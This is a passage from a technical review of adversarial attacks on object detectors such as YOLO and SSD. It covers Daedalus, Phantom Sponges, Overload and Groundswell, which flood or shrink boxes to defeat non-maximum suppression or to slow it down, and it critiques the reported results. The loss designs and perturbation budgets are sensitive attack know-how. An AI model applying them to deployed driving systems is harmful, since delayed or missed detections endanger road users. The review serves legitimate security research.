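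Researchers still use TOG to test defences. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, ran its fabrication attack for 50 steps against SSD and a version of SSD they designed to react less to small changes in the image. They too scored the results by mAP.

### What NMS still prevents

None of these attacks includes a loss term for how much the false boxes overlap. Kotuliak and colleagues list as an advantage of their loss that it can make a detector find several signs in one logo. But boxes of the same class that fit the same logo overlap heavily, so NMS would normally reduce them to one.

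The same limit applies to a whole image. Suppose an attacker raises the scores of all 25,200 YOLOv5 candidates in a 640 by 640 image, and all of them are "car" boxes of 160 by 160 pixels that lie inside the image. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS can't keep two boxes whose positions differ by 29 pixels or less both horizontally and vertically, because their IoU is above 0.5. The boxes' top-left corners all lie in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. If we divide this area into a 17 by 17 grid, each square is a little over 28 pixels wide and can contain the corner of at most one box that NMS keeps. NMS therefore keeps at most 289 boxes, about 1% of the candidates, however high their scores are.

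The table repeats the calculation for smaller boxes. In the staggered grid, neighbouring boxes overlap by slightly less than the NMS threshold, so NMS keeps them all.

| Size of every box | Side by side, no overlap | Staggered grid | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 × 160 pixels | 16 | 144 | 289 |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 64 | 738 | 1,521 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 256 | 3,268 | 6,724 |

Real outputs contain boxes of different sizes and classes, which loosens the limit. An 80×80-pixel box inside a 160×160-pixel box has an IoU of only 0.25, so NMS keeps both. Each class also has its own limit, unless the operator has configured NMS to compare boxes across classes.

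Raising scores alone can produce thousands of phantom boxes if the candidates that rise are small and overlap little. YOLOv3's smallest template is 10 by 13 pixels, and its finest grid places one every 8 pixels. If every box is the size of its template and centred in its cell, neighbouring boxes have an IoU of at most 0.24, so all 2,704 would survive NMS. The largest template is 373 by 326 pixels, and the coarsest grid places one every 32 pixels, so fewer than 40 of those 169 boxes would survive. TOG's fabrication loss doesn't distinguish between small and large boxes, because a candidate's contribution depends only on its objectness, so the number of phantom boxes that get past NMS depends on which candidates happen to rise.

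According to Chow and colleagues, DAG, an earlier attack that makes Faster R-CNN misclassify objects, raised the NMS threshold for region proposals to 0.90 so that more proposals remained to attack. An attacker who controls only the image can't change that threshold in someone else's detector, and has to avoid suppression by making the boxes smaller or moving them apart. Daedalus shrinks the boxes by including their size in its loss.

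## Daedalus: shrinking boxes so that suppression fails

Like TOG, Daedalus raises the scores of candidate boxes, but it also shrinks the boxes so that NMS removes fewer of them. Wang and colleagues first described the attack in 2019, and a journal version followed in 2021. It is named after the builder of the labyrinth because it surrounds real objects with a maze of false positives.

At a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes one of the two 100 × 100 pixel boxes on our parked car, whose centres are 20 pixels apart. Suppose an attacker shrinks both boxes to s × s pixels without moving their centres. As long as s is above 20, their IoU is (s − 20)/(s + 20), which falls to 0.5 at s = 60. At 15 × 15 pixels, there is a 5-pixel gap between the boxes, and both survive at any NMS threshold. In YOLOv3, shrinking the boxes from 100 × 100 to 15 × 15 pixels means lowering t_w and t_h by 1.9 each.

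Shrinking also ruins the previously correct detection. Under the table's assumptions, the first box originally fitted the car exactly and has the higher score.

| Side of both boxes | IoU between the boxes | IoU of the first box with the car | Output after NMS at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.67 | 1.00 | One correct box |
| 80 pixels | 0.60 | 0.64 | One correct box |
| 65 pixels | 0.53 | 0.42 | One false box |
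| 50 pixels | 0.43 | 0.25 | Two false boxes |
| 15 pixels | 0 | 0.02 | Two false boxes |

At 65 pixels, the detector already misses the car, even though NMS still works as intended. An attack that shrinks every box can therefore both hide real objects and add false ones.

### The three losses

Wang and colleagues wrote three losses and compared them. In the formulas below, c is a candidate's confidence (objectness times highest class score), a is the share of the image's area that its box covers, and d is the distance between the centres of two boxes:

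- pairwise loss: the average of (c − 1)², plus the average IoU over all pairs of boxes
- spreading loss: the average of (c − 1)² + a², plus the average of 1/d² over all pairs
- size loss: the average of (c − 1)² + a²

Each average covers the boxes whose highest class score is for the same class, and the loss then averages over the classes under attack. The attacker can choose all 80 COCO classes or just one, such as "person". (As printed, the spreading loss also pairs each box with itself, which would mean dividing by zero, so the computation has to leave those pairs out.)

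The (c − 1)² term pushes confidence towards 1, so that candidates pass the confidence threshold. Daedalus raises the product of objectness and class score, whereas TOG's fabrication loss raises objectness only. The gradient of the Daedalus term is also small for boxes that are already confident, whereas TOG's is largest for those boxes. If the class score is 1 and C is the objectness, the derivative of (C − 1)² with respect to the raw network output is −2C(1 − C)². Its size is 0.002 at an objectness of 0.001, 0.30 at one third, and 0.018 at 0.9.

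The pairwise loss attacks NMS most directly, but it takes a lot of computation. If all 10,647 YOLOv3 candidates had the same highest-scoring class, it would compute about 57 million IoUs at every step. The size loss computes only 10,647 areas. It works because boxes with different centres stop overlapping once they are small enough. Two boxes with the same centre are an exception, because shrinking both in proportion leaves their IoU unchanged.

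The a² term pushes large boxes to shrink much more strongly than small ones. Its derivative with respect to t_w is 2a², which is proportional to the fourth power of the side of a square box. In a 416 × 416 image, the derivative is about 0.99 for a box the size of YOLOv3's largest template, but only 0.007 for a 100 × 100 box. The loss therefore wouldn't necessarily shrink boxes to the 15 pixels in our car example, which only illustrates the principle. But large boxes are also the ones NMS removes most often. On the coarsest grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so square boxes there only need to shrink below 96 pixels a side for direct neighbours to survive a threshold of 0.5.

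### The search for a small perturbation

The constant that weights the loss against the size of the perturbation starts at 10. The search tries up to five values, lowering the constant after each successful attack and raising it after each failure.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable ω for each pixel value and sets the altered value to (tanh(ω) + 1)/2. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result stays in range.

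The attacker picks a fraction γ, and the attack succeeds if it lowers the loss by at least that fraction of its value on the clean image. Wang and colleagues call γ the "confidence" of the attack, but "strength" is less easily confused with the confidence of a box. At a strength of 0.3, the final loss must be at most 70% of the original.

This criterion mostly measures confidence. On a clean image, nearly every candidate has a confidence close to 0, so the (c − 1)² term starts near 1. If every box were the size of its template, the a² term would average about 0.009 over all candidates, so shrinking the boxes alone could lower the loss by about 1%. Reaching a strength of 0.3 would be equivalent to raising about 30% of the candidates from zero to full confidence.

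The attack described so far is the L2 version. Daedalus also has an L0 version, which is meant to change as few pixels as possible. At each step, it changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

### Why the cheapest loss won

Wang and colleagues ran the L2 attack on ten random COCO images with each loss, using one GPU, and chose the size loss for all their later tests.

| Loss | Average time per image | Success at strength 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
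|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 2,376 s | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Spreading | 1,549 s | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Size | 1,337 s | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The size loss was a sensible choice for speed, since it took 44% less time than the pairwise loss and succeeded at least as often at every strength. The success rates are weaker evidence, because success requires each loss to fall by a fraction of its own starting value. The pairwise and spreading losses each include a term for pairs of boxes, and if that term hardly falls, the whole loss is harder to reduce. The success rates also don't show which loss left the most false boxes after NMS, and they come from ten images, so the gap between 70% and 40% is three images.

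Even with the fastest loss function, the attack took 22 minutes per image, which is too slow to alter live video frame by frame. At that speed, attacking all 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set would take one GPU about 11 weeks, which may be why the tests used so few images.

### Results on COCO

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on YOLOv3, with an objectness threshold of 0.5 and all 80 classes under attack. They altered ten images at each strength from 0.1 to 0.9, and another 100 images at strengths of 0.3 and 0.7. They had full access to the model in every case.

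The false-positive share was at least 90% at an attack strength of 0.1 and reached 99.9% at high strength. mAP was between 45% and 59% on clean images and between 0% and 17.8% after the attack, with zero at every strength above 0.2. mAP from ten images is a rough figure, but a fall to zero is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The Daedalus paper also reports how many boxes YOLOv3 output for 100 clean images and their altered versions. The total rose from 812 to 286,469, or from about 8 per image to 2,865. More than a quarter of YOLOv3's candidate boxes for the altered images therefore remained in the output.

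Wang and colleagues stress that the share reaches 99.9% "even with a stricter NMS threshold", but the strictest they tried was 0.5. The higher thresholds they tried, up to 0.95, help the attacker. Operators often use lower values. *Phantom Sponges* gives 0.45 as the common default for YOLO models, and Bodla and colleagues used 0.3 as the default for two other detectors. In our example, the boxes would have to shrink below 53 pixels to survive a threshold of 0.45, and below 37 pixels to survive 0.3. A lower threshold would probably make little difference at high strength, because there are so many false boxes, but it might matter at low strength.

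At low attack strength, raising the NMS threshold slightly reduced the false-positive share, which seems odd because a more permissive filter should let more repeats through. Bodla and colleagues describe an effect that might explain this: a high-scoring box that fits an object badly can suppress a lower-scoring one that fits it well. A higher threshold keeps both, which adds a correct box. A few extra correct boxes would lower the share noticeably only when the attack is weak.

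Wang and colleagues also attacked RetinaNet and SSD, two other single-pass detectors, and showed altered images that produced dense false boxes on both. They also tried printed posters and a single perturbation against several detectors.

### Is the perturbation imperceptible?

Wang and colleagues call the necessary distortion imperceptible. Their measurements support this at low strength but not at high. The table gives the average distortion over ten images.

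| Strength | L2 version | L0 version | Typical change per pixel value, L2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 131 | 88 | 4 steps of 255 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 440 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | 345 | 736 | 7 steps |
| 0.7 | 1,835 | 1,992 | 15 steps |
| 0.9 | 14,391 | No success | 42 steps |

The last column is converted from the distortion figures, assuming they are sums of squared changes in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. They can't be L2 norms on that scale, because the largest possible norm for a 416 by 416 colour image is 721. They could be L2 norms on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make the typical change about 20 steps at a strength of 0.9 and only 0.13 at 0.3. That is less likely, because the Daedalus code saves the altered images as PNG files, and rounding to whole steps would erase most changes as small as 0.13.

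On either reading, a strength of 0.9 changes a typical pixel value by more than twice the maximum change TOG allows for any value. People would probably notice noise of that size, at least on smooth surfaces. The highest false-positive shares come from strong attacks, so the 99.9% share and the low distortion claimed in the abstract come from different images. But mAP had already fallen to zero at a strength of 0.3, where the average distortion was lowest, so an attacker who only wants to make the detector useless doesn't need visible noise.

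The L0 version did worse between strengths of 0.2 and 0.7. Wang and colleagues explain that each grid cell detects objects in its own part of the image, so cells with no altered pixels nearby still produce normal boxes, which NMS filters as usual. To fill the whole output with false boxes, the L0 version ends up changing most of the pixels anyway.

### Duplicates or phantoms?

Most of the false positives appear to be new boxes rather than duplicates on real objects, although Wang and colleagues describe them as redundant boxes that NMS fails to remove. In YOLOv4, as an earlier section reported, at most four grid positions respond strongly to an object. If YOLOv3 behaves similarly and all three anchors at each position pass the confidence threshold, 8 objects give at most about 100 strong candidates. The output for the average altered image had 2,865 boxes. Nearly all of these must have started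 below the threshold, so the attack created the surplus before NMS, by raising their scores.

Many of these boxes probably cover only empty background, because the loss applies to candidates everywhere in the image. Others will be small boxes on real objects, and the paper's totals don't separate the two.

How much the shrinking contributes is also unclear. Even without it, all 2,704 boxes from YOLOv3's smallest template could survive NMS, which is close to the number that Wang and colleagues found per image. All three of their losses reduce box size or overlap, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of shrinking, but running the attack with only the confidence term would have. Shrinking must matter for large boxes, which NMS would otherwise reduce to a few dozen, but it may not be the main cause of the high count.

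### Soft-NMS and two attempted defences

Daedalus also defeats soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Bodla and colleagues propose a linear version and a Gaussian one, which multiplies the score by exp(−IoU²/σ), where σ sets how gently the score falls. In both versions the factor is 1 when the IoU is 0, so small, separate boxes keep their full scores, just as they survive ordinary NMS.

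Wang and colleagues tested both versions on YOLOv3. The false-positive share was 100% at every strength for the L0 attack and at strengths above 0.2 for the L2 attack. These figures are hard to interpret without the share for unattacked images, because soft-NMS normally keeps many low-scoring boxes. Bodla and colleagues allowed up to 400 detections per COCO image, so an image with 8 objects and 400 detections would have a false-positive share of at least 98% without any attack. The extra boxes do little harm to average precision, the score soft-NMS is designed to improve, but they make the false-positive share a poor way to compare soft-NMS with ordinary NMS.

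Wang and colleagues first tried a minimum box size as a defence. They compared box sizes in clean and altered images and discarded every box below 10^3.62, or about 4,170. This must be an area in square pixels, equal to a box of about 65 by 65. On ten altered images, the filter barely changed the false-positive share or mAP.

Neither the false-positive share nor mAP would have clearly shown a partial success. If the filter removed 90% of 2,865 boxes and left 3 correct ones, the false-positive share would fall only from 99.9% to 99.0%. mAP would stay low because the filter can't restore a real detection that the attack has shrunk. Even if a 65-pixel minimum stopped the flood of false positives, it would be a bad defence because it would delete a real pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall.

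The other defence, MagNet, uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a clean image from a distorted one. Wang and colleagues ran the altered images through it before detection. At a matching IoU of 0.5, the false-positive share stayed above 60% and mAP stayed below 45%. At 0.75, the false-positive share stayed above 70% and mAP below 30%. They concluded that the autoencoder hardly helped, partly because objects in the reconstructed images no longer had the right positions and classes.

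That verdict may understate how much the autoencoder reduced false boxes. A share of 60% means 1.5 false boxes per correct box, while the undefended detector had at least 9. If the best results came close to 60%, the autoencoder cut the ratio of false to correct boxes by more than half, though the detector's output was still too poor to rely on.

An operator could also use the reconstruction error, the difference between the image before and after the autoencoder, as an alarm. This error did not rise until the attack strength reached 0.5, so the alarm would miss weaker attacks that had already reduced mAP to zero.

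### A result about older detectors

The three detectors in these tests date from 2018 or earlier, and Daedalus can't be used unchanged on newer ones. The review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* (2026) lists YOLOv8 among the models without an objectness score. To attack such a model, an attacker would have to replace the product in the (c − 1)² term with the highest class score. This change is easy, but the figures for YOLOv3 don't show how well the modified attack would work.

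*NumbOD*, a paper on a later attack, objects more broadly that attacks designed around a specific component such as NMS are hard to extend to other detectors. Gu and colleagues report that an independent retest found that Daedalus did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. The YOLOv3 results are still good evidence that an attacker with full access can flood that detector with false boxes, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could do the same to a current detector without having its weights.

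## Phantom boxes that slow suppression down

Daedalus makes a detector's output wrong, but the thousands of boxes it sends to NMS also take time to process. Since 2022, several groups have designed latency attacks, which mainly aim to delay the detector's output. A car that detects a pedestrian too late may hit them even if the detection is correct.

YOLO's network does the same calculations for every image of a given size, so changing the picture doesn't slow it down. *Phantom Sponges* first tried sponge examples, inputs that activate more of a network's neurons so that the hardware can skip less work. This failed because most of YOLO's activations are already non-zero on ordinary images. *Can't Slow me Down*, a paper on adversarial training against latency attacks, notes the same limit for vision tasks. *Phantom Sponges* then targeted NMS, whose workload depends on how many candidates pass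 the confidence threshold.

### Why more candidates take more time

*Overload* divides NMS on a graphics processor (GPU) into four steps. If n boxes enter:

1. Filtering by confidence takes time proportional to n.
2. Sorting by confidence takes time proportional to n log n.
3. Computing the IoU of every pair takes time proportional to n².
4. Pruning, which goes down the sorted list and deletes boxes that overlap a kept box too much, takes time proportional to n² at worst.

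The last two steps dominate when n is large. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so increasing the number of boxes from 100 to 20,000 increases the number of pairs from 4,950 to 199,990,000, a factor of about 40,000.

The running time rises far less than that, because a GPU compares many pairs at once and has fixed overheads even when there are few boxes. *Overload* therefore treats NMS time as constant up to a certain number of boxes, which depends on the GPU, and as proportional to n² beyond it. A moderate flood of boxes adds little delay even on a small computer like the NVIDIA Jetson NX, where one attacked image with 4,098 candidates took 18.7 milliseconds in total, while clean images took 14.1 to 16.9.

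In the worst case, NMS keeps one box per round and compares it with all those that remain. The total number of comparisons is therefore the sum of n − 1, n − 2 and so on, not their product. *Phantom Sponges* mistakenly gives a much faster growth rate, n factorial, and a follow-up paper repeats the mistake. Ten boxes need at most 45 comparisons, whereas 10 factorial is 3,628,800.

Detector designers had noticed that NMS could be slow before anyone attacked it. *BlitzNet* (2017) reports that NMS sometimes became the slowest part of a detector when a class had many candidate boxes. Its designers kept only the 400 highest-scoring boxes per class before NMS and found little loss of accuracy. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) measured longer NMS times at lower confidence thresholds, because more boxes got through. It also notes that published speeds for YOLO models typically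 leave out NMS, so they don't measure the step that an attacker can slow down.

### Why the survivors matter less

The greedy routine described earlier stops comparing a box once it has deleted it. Given 20,000 identical boxes, it keeps the first and deletes the rest after 19,999 comparisons. If none of the boxes overlap, it has to make all 200 million comparisons. A latency attack would therefore seem to need boxes that survive suppression, as Daedalus does.

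*Overload* argues that survival hardly matters, because the usual GPU code computes the IoU of every pair before it deletes anything. Only the pruning step then depends on the number of survivors, b:

NMS time ≈ s(n² + bn)

Here s is a constant fitted to the measurements. The time is about sn² if almost no boxes survive and 2sn² if all of them do, so survivors can at most double it. Doubling the number of boxes that enter suppression at least quadruples the time if the same fraction survives.

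The researchers checked this with synthetic boxes. In one test all the boxes were identical, so only one survived, and in another they set the NMS threshold to 1 so that NMS deleted nothing. The second test took about twice as long as the first at any number of boxes, whereas adding boxes increased the time up to 20-fold. This result depends on the implementation, because a routine that computes overlaps only as needed would finish much sooner on identical boxes.

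They then changed the NMS threshold on images they had attacked. The table gives figures for the image with the median total running time, using YOLOv5s on the Jetson NX.

| NMS threshold | Boxes entering NMS | Boxes surviving | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,579 | 550 | 200.0 ms |
| 0.45 | 24,000 | 2,250 | 217.8 ms |
| 0.80 | 24,345 | 12,504 | 234.7 ms |
| 1 | 24,381 | 24,381 | 245.4 ms |

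From the first row to the last, the number of surviving boxes rises 44-fold but the time rises only 23%, and part of the extra time probably comes from the larger number of boxes entering suppression. The results for YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model, fit the argument less well. Its median time rose from 52.1 milliseconds at the lowest threshold to 139.2 milliseconds at the highest, even though fewer boxes entered.

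Unstable timings may explain much of this. In two other tests in the paper, the median YOLOv5s image had 22,273 boxes entering suppression and 2,617 surviving it, but took 167.4 milliseconds in one test and 209.6 in the other. The measurements are good evidence that a long delay requires a great many candidates, but they are too noisy to show exactly how much the survivors add to it.

### One pattern for every frame

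Phantom Sponges uses a universal perturbation, so it can alter live video, whereas Daedalus needed 22 minutes for each image. The attack has three aims: to get more candidates into NMS, to shrink them so that fewer are deleted, and to preserve the original detections so that nobody notices the attack. *Phantom Sponges* gives each aim its own loss term:

- max-objects loss: the sum of (0.25 − confidence) over all candidates still below the confidence threshold of 0.25, divided by the total number of candidates
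- box-area loss: the average area, as a share of the image, of the boxes that pass the threshold
- IoU loss: for each box reported on the clean image, 1 minus its highest IoU with any box reported on the altered image, averaged over the clean image's boxes

Confidence here is objectness times the score for a class the attacker chooses. A candidate at 0.05 adds 0.20 to the first sum, while one at 0.30 adds nothing. Daedalus pushes every candidate's confidence towards 1, but this loss does not reward raising it past the threshold.

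That restraint probably helps preserve the original detections. A phantom box that barely passes the confidence threshold can't suppress a real car with a score of 0.8. It also ranks below the real detections, which would explain why Phantom Sponges lowered mAP by only 16% in the test by Winter and colleagues. But low scores also make the attack more fragile, since a higher confidence threshold than the attacker expected would probably remove many of the phantom boxes.

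The researchers targeted the "car" class in most of their tests. Targeting a single class matters if NMS processes each class separately, since 20,000 boxes of one class make 200 million pairs, while the same boxes spread evenly over 80 classes make only 2.5 million. In their tests with this kind of NMS, targeting one class greatly increased the delay. It made little difference with the class-shifting method in the Ultralytics code, which processes all the boxes together.

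The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, and the weights of the first and third add up to 1. The researchers trained each perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others from the same collection. They used Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), which contains 100,000 varied driving images; the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), another set of street images; and PASCAL VOC. The table shows the time for NMS alone on YOLOv5s, the number of candidates entering NMS, and recall measured against the detector's own output on the clean images.

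| Images | Clean | Moderate setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | 2.2 ms, 80 candidates | 13 ms, 9,000 candidates, 77% recall | 37.1 ms, 19,200 candidates, 18% recall |
| MTSD | 2.1 ms, 40 candidates | 12.1 ms, 8,700 candidates, 78.1% recall | 37 ms, 19,400 candidates, 10% recall |
| PASCAL VOC | 2.2 ms, 50 candidates | 5.4 ms, 3,000 candidates, 72% recall | 32.6 ms, 18,200 candidates, 3.7% recall |

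The moderate setting has an L2 budget of 30 and an IoU loss weight of 0.4, while the strongest has a budget of 70 and no IoU loss. In a 640 by 640 colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these budgets allow a typical change of about 7 and 16 steps out of 255, respectively. TOG limits the change to any single pixel value to 8 steps. Random noise within the same L2 budgets did not slow NMS, so the delay comes from the pattern of the noise, not just its amount.

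With the IoU loss, the perturbation placed phantom boxes towards the sides of the frame rather than in the centre. This is easier in driving images because the cars are usually in similar places. Objects in PASCAL VOC can be anywhere, which is probably why the moderate setting added only a third as many candidates there as in driving images.

The loss weights were hard to balance. Too much weight on the IoU loss left the perturbation empty, since an unchanged image preserves every detection. Too much weight on the box-area loss also reduced the number of candidates, perhaps because the attack couldn't shrink so many boxes enough.

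The researchers also ran the strongest setting on 15 driving videos from another dataset, LISA. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second. All of the extra 37.5 milliseconds came from NMS. The researchers call this a 251% increase, but the increase is 152%, because the attacked time is about 251% of the original. They had trained the perturbation on BDD, so it transferred to a second driving dataset, although Gu and colleagues report that an independent retest found no such transfer.

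The video result and the claim of stealth come from different settings. On BDD, the strongest setting preserved only 18% of the original detections. The moderate one preserved 77% but increased the total time by about 45%, or 10.8 milliseconds of NMS. Even at the moderate setting, somebody watching the output might well notice the missing detections.

### Penalising overlap directly

The box-area loss reduces overlap indirectly. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the average IoU over all pairs of boxes, but used the original area term for images where the list of IoUs exceeded the available memory. Their loss is similar to the pairwise loss that Wang and colleagues tried for Daedalus.

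The comparison of the two versions used BDD images and four sizes of YOLOv5. The headline result is a 550% increase in NMS time on YOLOv5s, from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds. But the original attack had failed at that setting, passing 107 candidates to NMS, about the same as a clean image. The result therefore gives little evidence of how much better the new loss is when both attacks work.

| L2 budget, weights of the three terms | Original: NMS time, candidates, recall | Modified: NMS time, candidates, recall |
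|---|---|---|
| 30; 0.7, 10, 0.3 | 1.9 ms, 5,201, 59.2% | 3.3 ms, 7,825, 64.3% |
| 70; 0.6, 20, 0.4 | 0.8 ms, 107, 98.8% | 5.2 ms, 11,109, 54.1% |
| 70; 0.7, 10, 0.3 | 7.5 ms, 11,972, 40.3% | 6.6 ms, 12,485, 51.2% |
| 70; 0.7, 20, 0.3 | 5.8 ms, 11,638, 31.7% | 7.2 ms, 12,478, 51.1% |

The original attack worked in seven of the eight settings on YOLOv5s. The modified version took longer in four of these and less time in three. This mixed result fits *Overload*'s argument, since reducing overlap mainly increases the number of survivors. (The results for the medium model are less reliable, because some of them are identical to those for the small and large models, which suggests a copying error.)

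The modified version was more consistent at preserving detections, with recall rising by 5 to 19 percentage points across all seven settings. One likely reason is that the area loss shrinks every box above the threshold, including correct ones, which then no longer fit their objects. The pairwise loss does not push a box that overlaps nothing to shrink, and it discourages overlap between phantom boxes and real detections.

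### Raising scores and nothing else

If survivors hardly matter, an attacker can do without any term for size or overlap. The Overload attack only raises confidence scores. It maximises the sum of an increasing function F of each candidate's confidence, and the choice of F makes a big difference. *Overload* reports four versions, tested on YOLOv5s:

| F(x) | Slope as x rises | Median candidates | Median total time |
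|---|---|---|---|
| log x | Falls | 22,273 | 167.4 ms |
| tanh x | Falls | 19,677 | 192.1 ms |
| x²/2 | Rises | 6,934 | 21.4 ms |
| −log(1 − x) | Rises | 10,955 | 26.6 ms |

The function's slope determines which candidates the attack raises most. The slope of log x is 100 at a confidence of 0.01 and 1.1 at 0.9, so the attack mainly raises weak candidates. The slope of −log(1 − x) is about 1 at 0.01 and 10 at 0.9, so the attack keeps raising boxes that have already passed the threshold. TOG's fabrication loss applies −log(1 − x) to objectness, so it is probably a poor choice for flooding NMS, although TOG's sign-only steps may reduce this effect.

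Overload also uses spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a weight that sets how strongly the attack changes its pixels at each step. The weight falls when a cell already has plenty of boxes or when further changes add no more, which shifts the attack toward areas with fewer boxes. On YOLOv5s, spatial attention raised the median number of candidates from 22,273 to 24,000, close to the maximum of 25,200. On YOLOv5n the gain was larger, from 16,755 to 22,363.

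The researchers altered 1,000 random COCO images one at a time, with full access to the model. On the Jetson NX, the median total time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, about 13 times as long. The median for YOLOv5n rose about 11-fold, from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds, but its results varied a lot, and a tenth of its images took 22.6 milliseconds or less. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 3 metres in 217.8 milliseconds, compared with 23 centimetres in 16.4 milliseconds.

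The delay was much smaller on faster hardware. In a test of a complete pipeline, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds on the Jetson, but only from 16 to 54 on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Altering just a quarter of the images was enough to raise the Jetson's average to 81 milliseconds.

Leaving out the other loss terms made the attack fast. It took about 3 minutes for 16 images on one GPU, while Daedalus took about 145 minutes for ten images. Adding a pairwise IoU term exhausted the GPU's 32 gigabytes of memory. An area term fit in memory but raised the time to 4 minutes without improving the attack. These two tests are more direct evidence against the extra terms than the comparison with Daedalus, which has a different aim.

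Newer models also pass many phantom boxes to suppression, but some limit the number. The median attacked image had 20,578 candidates on YOLOv7 and 8,313 on YOLOv8s. YOLOv8s can produce at most 8,400, a third of YOLOv5's maximum, which lowers the maximum number of candidate pairs from 318 million to 35 million. On SSD, the attack produced only about 300 to 1,000 candidates. SSD's class scores must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the researchers say their loss would need adapting.

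### Protecting the middle of the image

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) describes Groundswell, a universal attack that preserves detections without an IoU loss. Its loss has only a max-objects term and a box-area term, similar to those in Phantom Sponges. The attack divides the image into three horizontal bands and changes pixels only in the top and bottom bands, where driving images mostly show sky and road. In 2,000 BDD images, a middle band covering 30% of the picture contained over 71% of the objects.

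The attacker chooses what share of the original objects should lie in the protected band. After each round of training, the method widens the band if it contains too few of them and narrows it if it contains too many. With a target of 0.8, the band settled at about 40% of the image.

Xia and colleagues compared the attack with others on BDD, giving each an L2 budget of 70. The table shows the results for YOLOv5s on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU.

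| Attack | Candidates | Total time | NMS time | Recall of original detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 15.2 ms | 1.7 ms | 100% |
| Groundswell, target 0 | 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 30.7 ms | 18.1% |
| Groundswell, target 0.4 | 17,300 | 38.4 ms | 23.8 ms | 38.2% |
| Groundswell, target 0.8 | 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 11.6 ms | 64.3% |
| Phantom Sponges, IoU weight 0 | 18,900 | 39.8 ms | 26.2 ms | 18% |
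| Phantom Sponges, IoU weight 0.2 | 15,500 | 29.3 ms | 16.9 ms | 45.6% |
| Phantom Sponges, IoU weight 0.3 | 13,300 | 24.9 ms | 12.8 ms | 62.9% |

The paper's text reports a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and a rise of about 250% in total time. As Gu and colleagues point out, the paper's table gives smaller increases, 188-fold for candidates and 172% for total time (2.7 times as long).

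Both attacks face the same trade-off, and Groundswell barely improves it. At about 64% recall, the two differ by 300 candidates and 0.9 milliseconds. That gap is too small to matter, since the time spent outside NMS, which should be constant, varies by almost 4 milliseconds between rows. Groundswell's main advantage is that it is faster to prepare. One pass through the training images took about 50 seconds instead of 250, or roughly 1.4 hours instead of 7 for the full 100 passes.

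The results also suggest why flooding hides real objects. A tiny phantom box has too little IoU with a full-sized car's box to suppress it in NMS, so most of the damage probably comes from the altered pixels on and around the car. Leaving the middle band untouched raised recall from 18% to 64% without any loss term for the original detections. But more than 80% of the original objects were inside the band, so the detector still lost some objects whose own pixels were mostly or entirely unaltered. Changes around an object can therefore affect its detection, as with the background patches of Li and colleagues.

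Xia and colleagues take 30 milliseconds as the limit for highly automated driving. Gu and colleagues object that no single limit exists, because the acceptable delay depends on factors such as speed and braking distance. Under the version that preserves 64% of detections, YOLOv5s stayed within the 30-millisecond limit, taking 24.0 milliseconds on the RTX 3090, 29.3 on an RTX 3080 and 19.2 on an RTX 4080. The versions that exceeded the limit on these GPUs lost more than half of the original detections.

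On newer detectors, no version of Groundswell raised the total time to 30 milliseconds. The strongest raised it from 12.8 to 18.2 milliseconds on YOLOv8s and from 15.3 to 20.9 on YOLOv11s. These models passed at most 7,500 candidates to NMS under the attack. The delay would probably be longer on a slower computer, but Xia and colleagues tested only desktop GPUs.

### Many candidates, fewer reported boxes

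If an attacker creates 20,000 phantom boxes in ten tight clusters, NMS keeps only ten of them. This would be a failure for Daedalus, but a latency attack on the usual GPU code works nearly as well with these clusters as with the same number of boxes arranged any other way.

In practice, latency attacks also inflate false positives. On the median YOLOv5s image in *Overload*, NMS deleted 91% of the 24,000 candidates but left 2,250 boxes, compared with 3 on the clean image. The detector still found 44% of the original objects, but mAP fell below 0.001, so the phantom boxes must have outranked most of the real ones. *Overload* keeps rewarding higher objectness after a candidate has passed the threshold, whereas *Phantom Sponges* does not.

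These figures also suggest that Daedalus may not need to shrink its boxes. On YOLOv3, Overload left 2,562 boxes on the median image with no loss term for size or overlap, while Daedalus left an average of 2,865. The image sizes and thresholds probably differed, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but they support the suspicion that both attacks produce most of their false boxes by raising the scores.

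The published results for Phantom Sponges, its modified version and Groundswell give the number of candidates entering NMS but not the number of boxes that survive it. The attacks' loss terms for size or overlap should let many phantom boxes through. The number that survive matters for a tracker or any other system that uses the detector's output, because it receives only those boxes.

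## Testing attacks on COCO and BDD100K

Wang and colleagues tested Daedalus on COCO, while Phantom Sponges and its successors mostly used BDD100K. The two datasets differ so much that the same attack could give quite different false-positive figures on each.

| | COCO, 2017 version | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Everyday photographs | Frames from dashcam videos |
| Training, validation and test images | 118,287, 5,000 and about 41,000 | 70,000, 10,000 and 20,000 |
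| Usual image size | 640 pixels on the longer side | 1,280 × 720 pixels |
| Classes | 80 | 10 |
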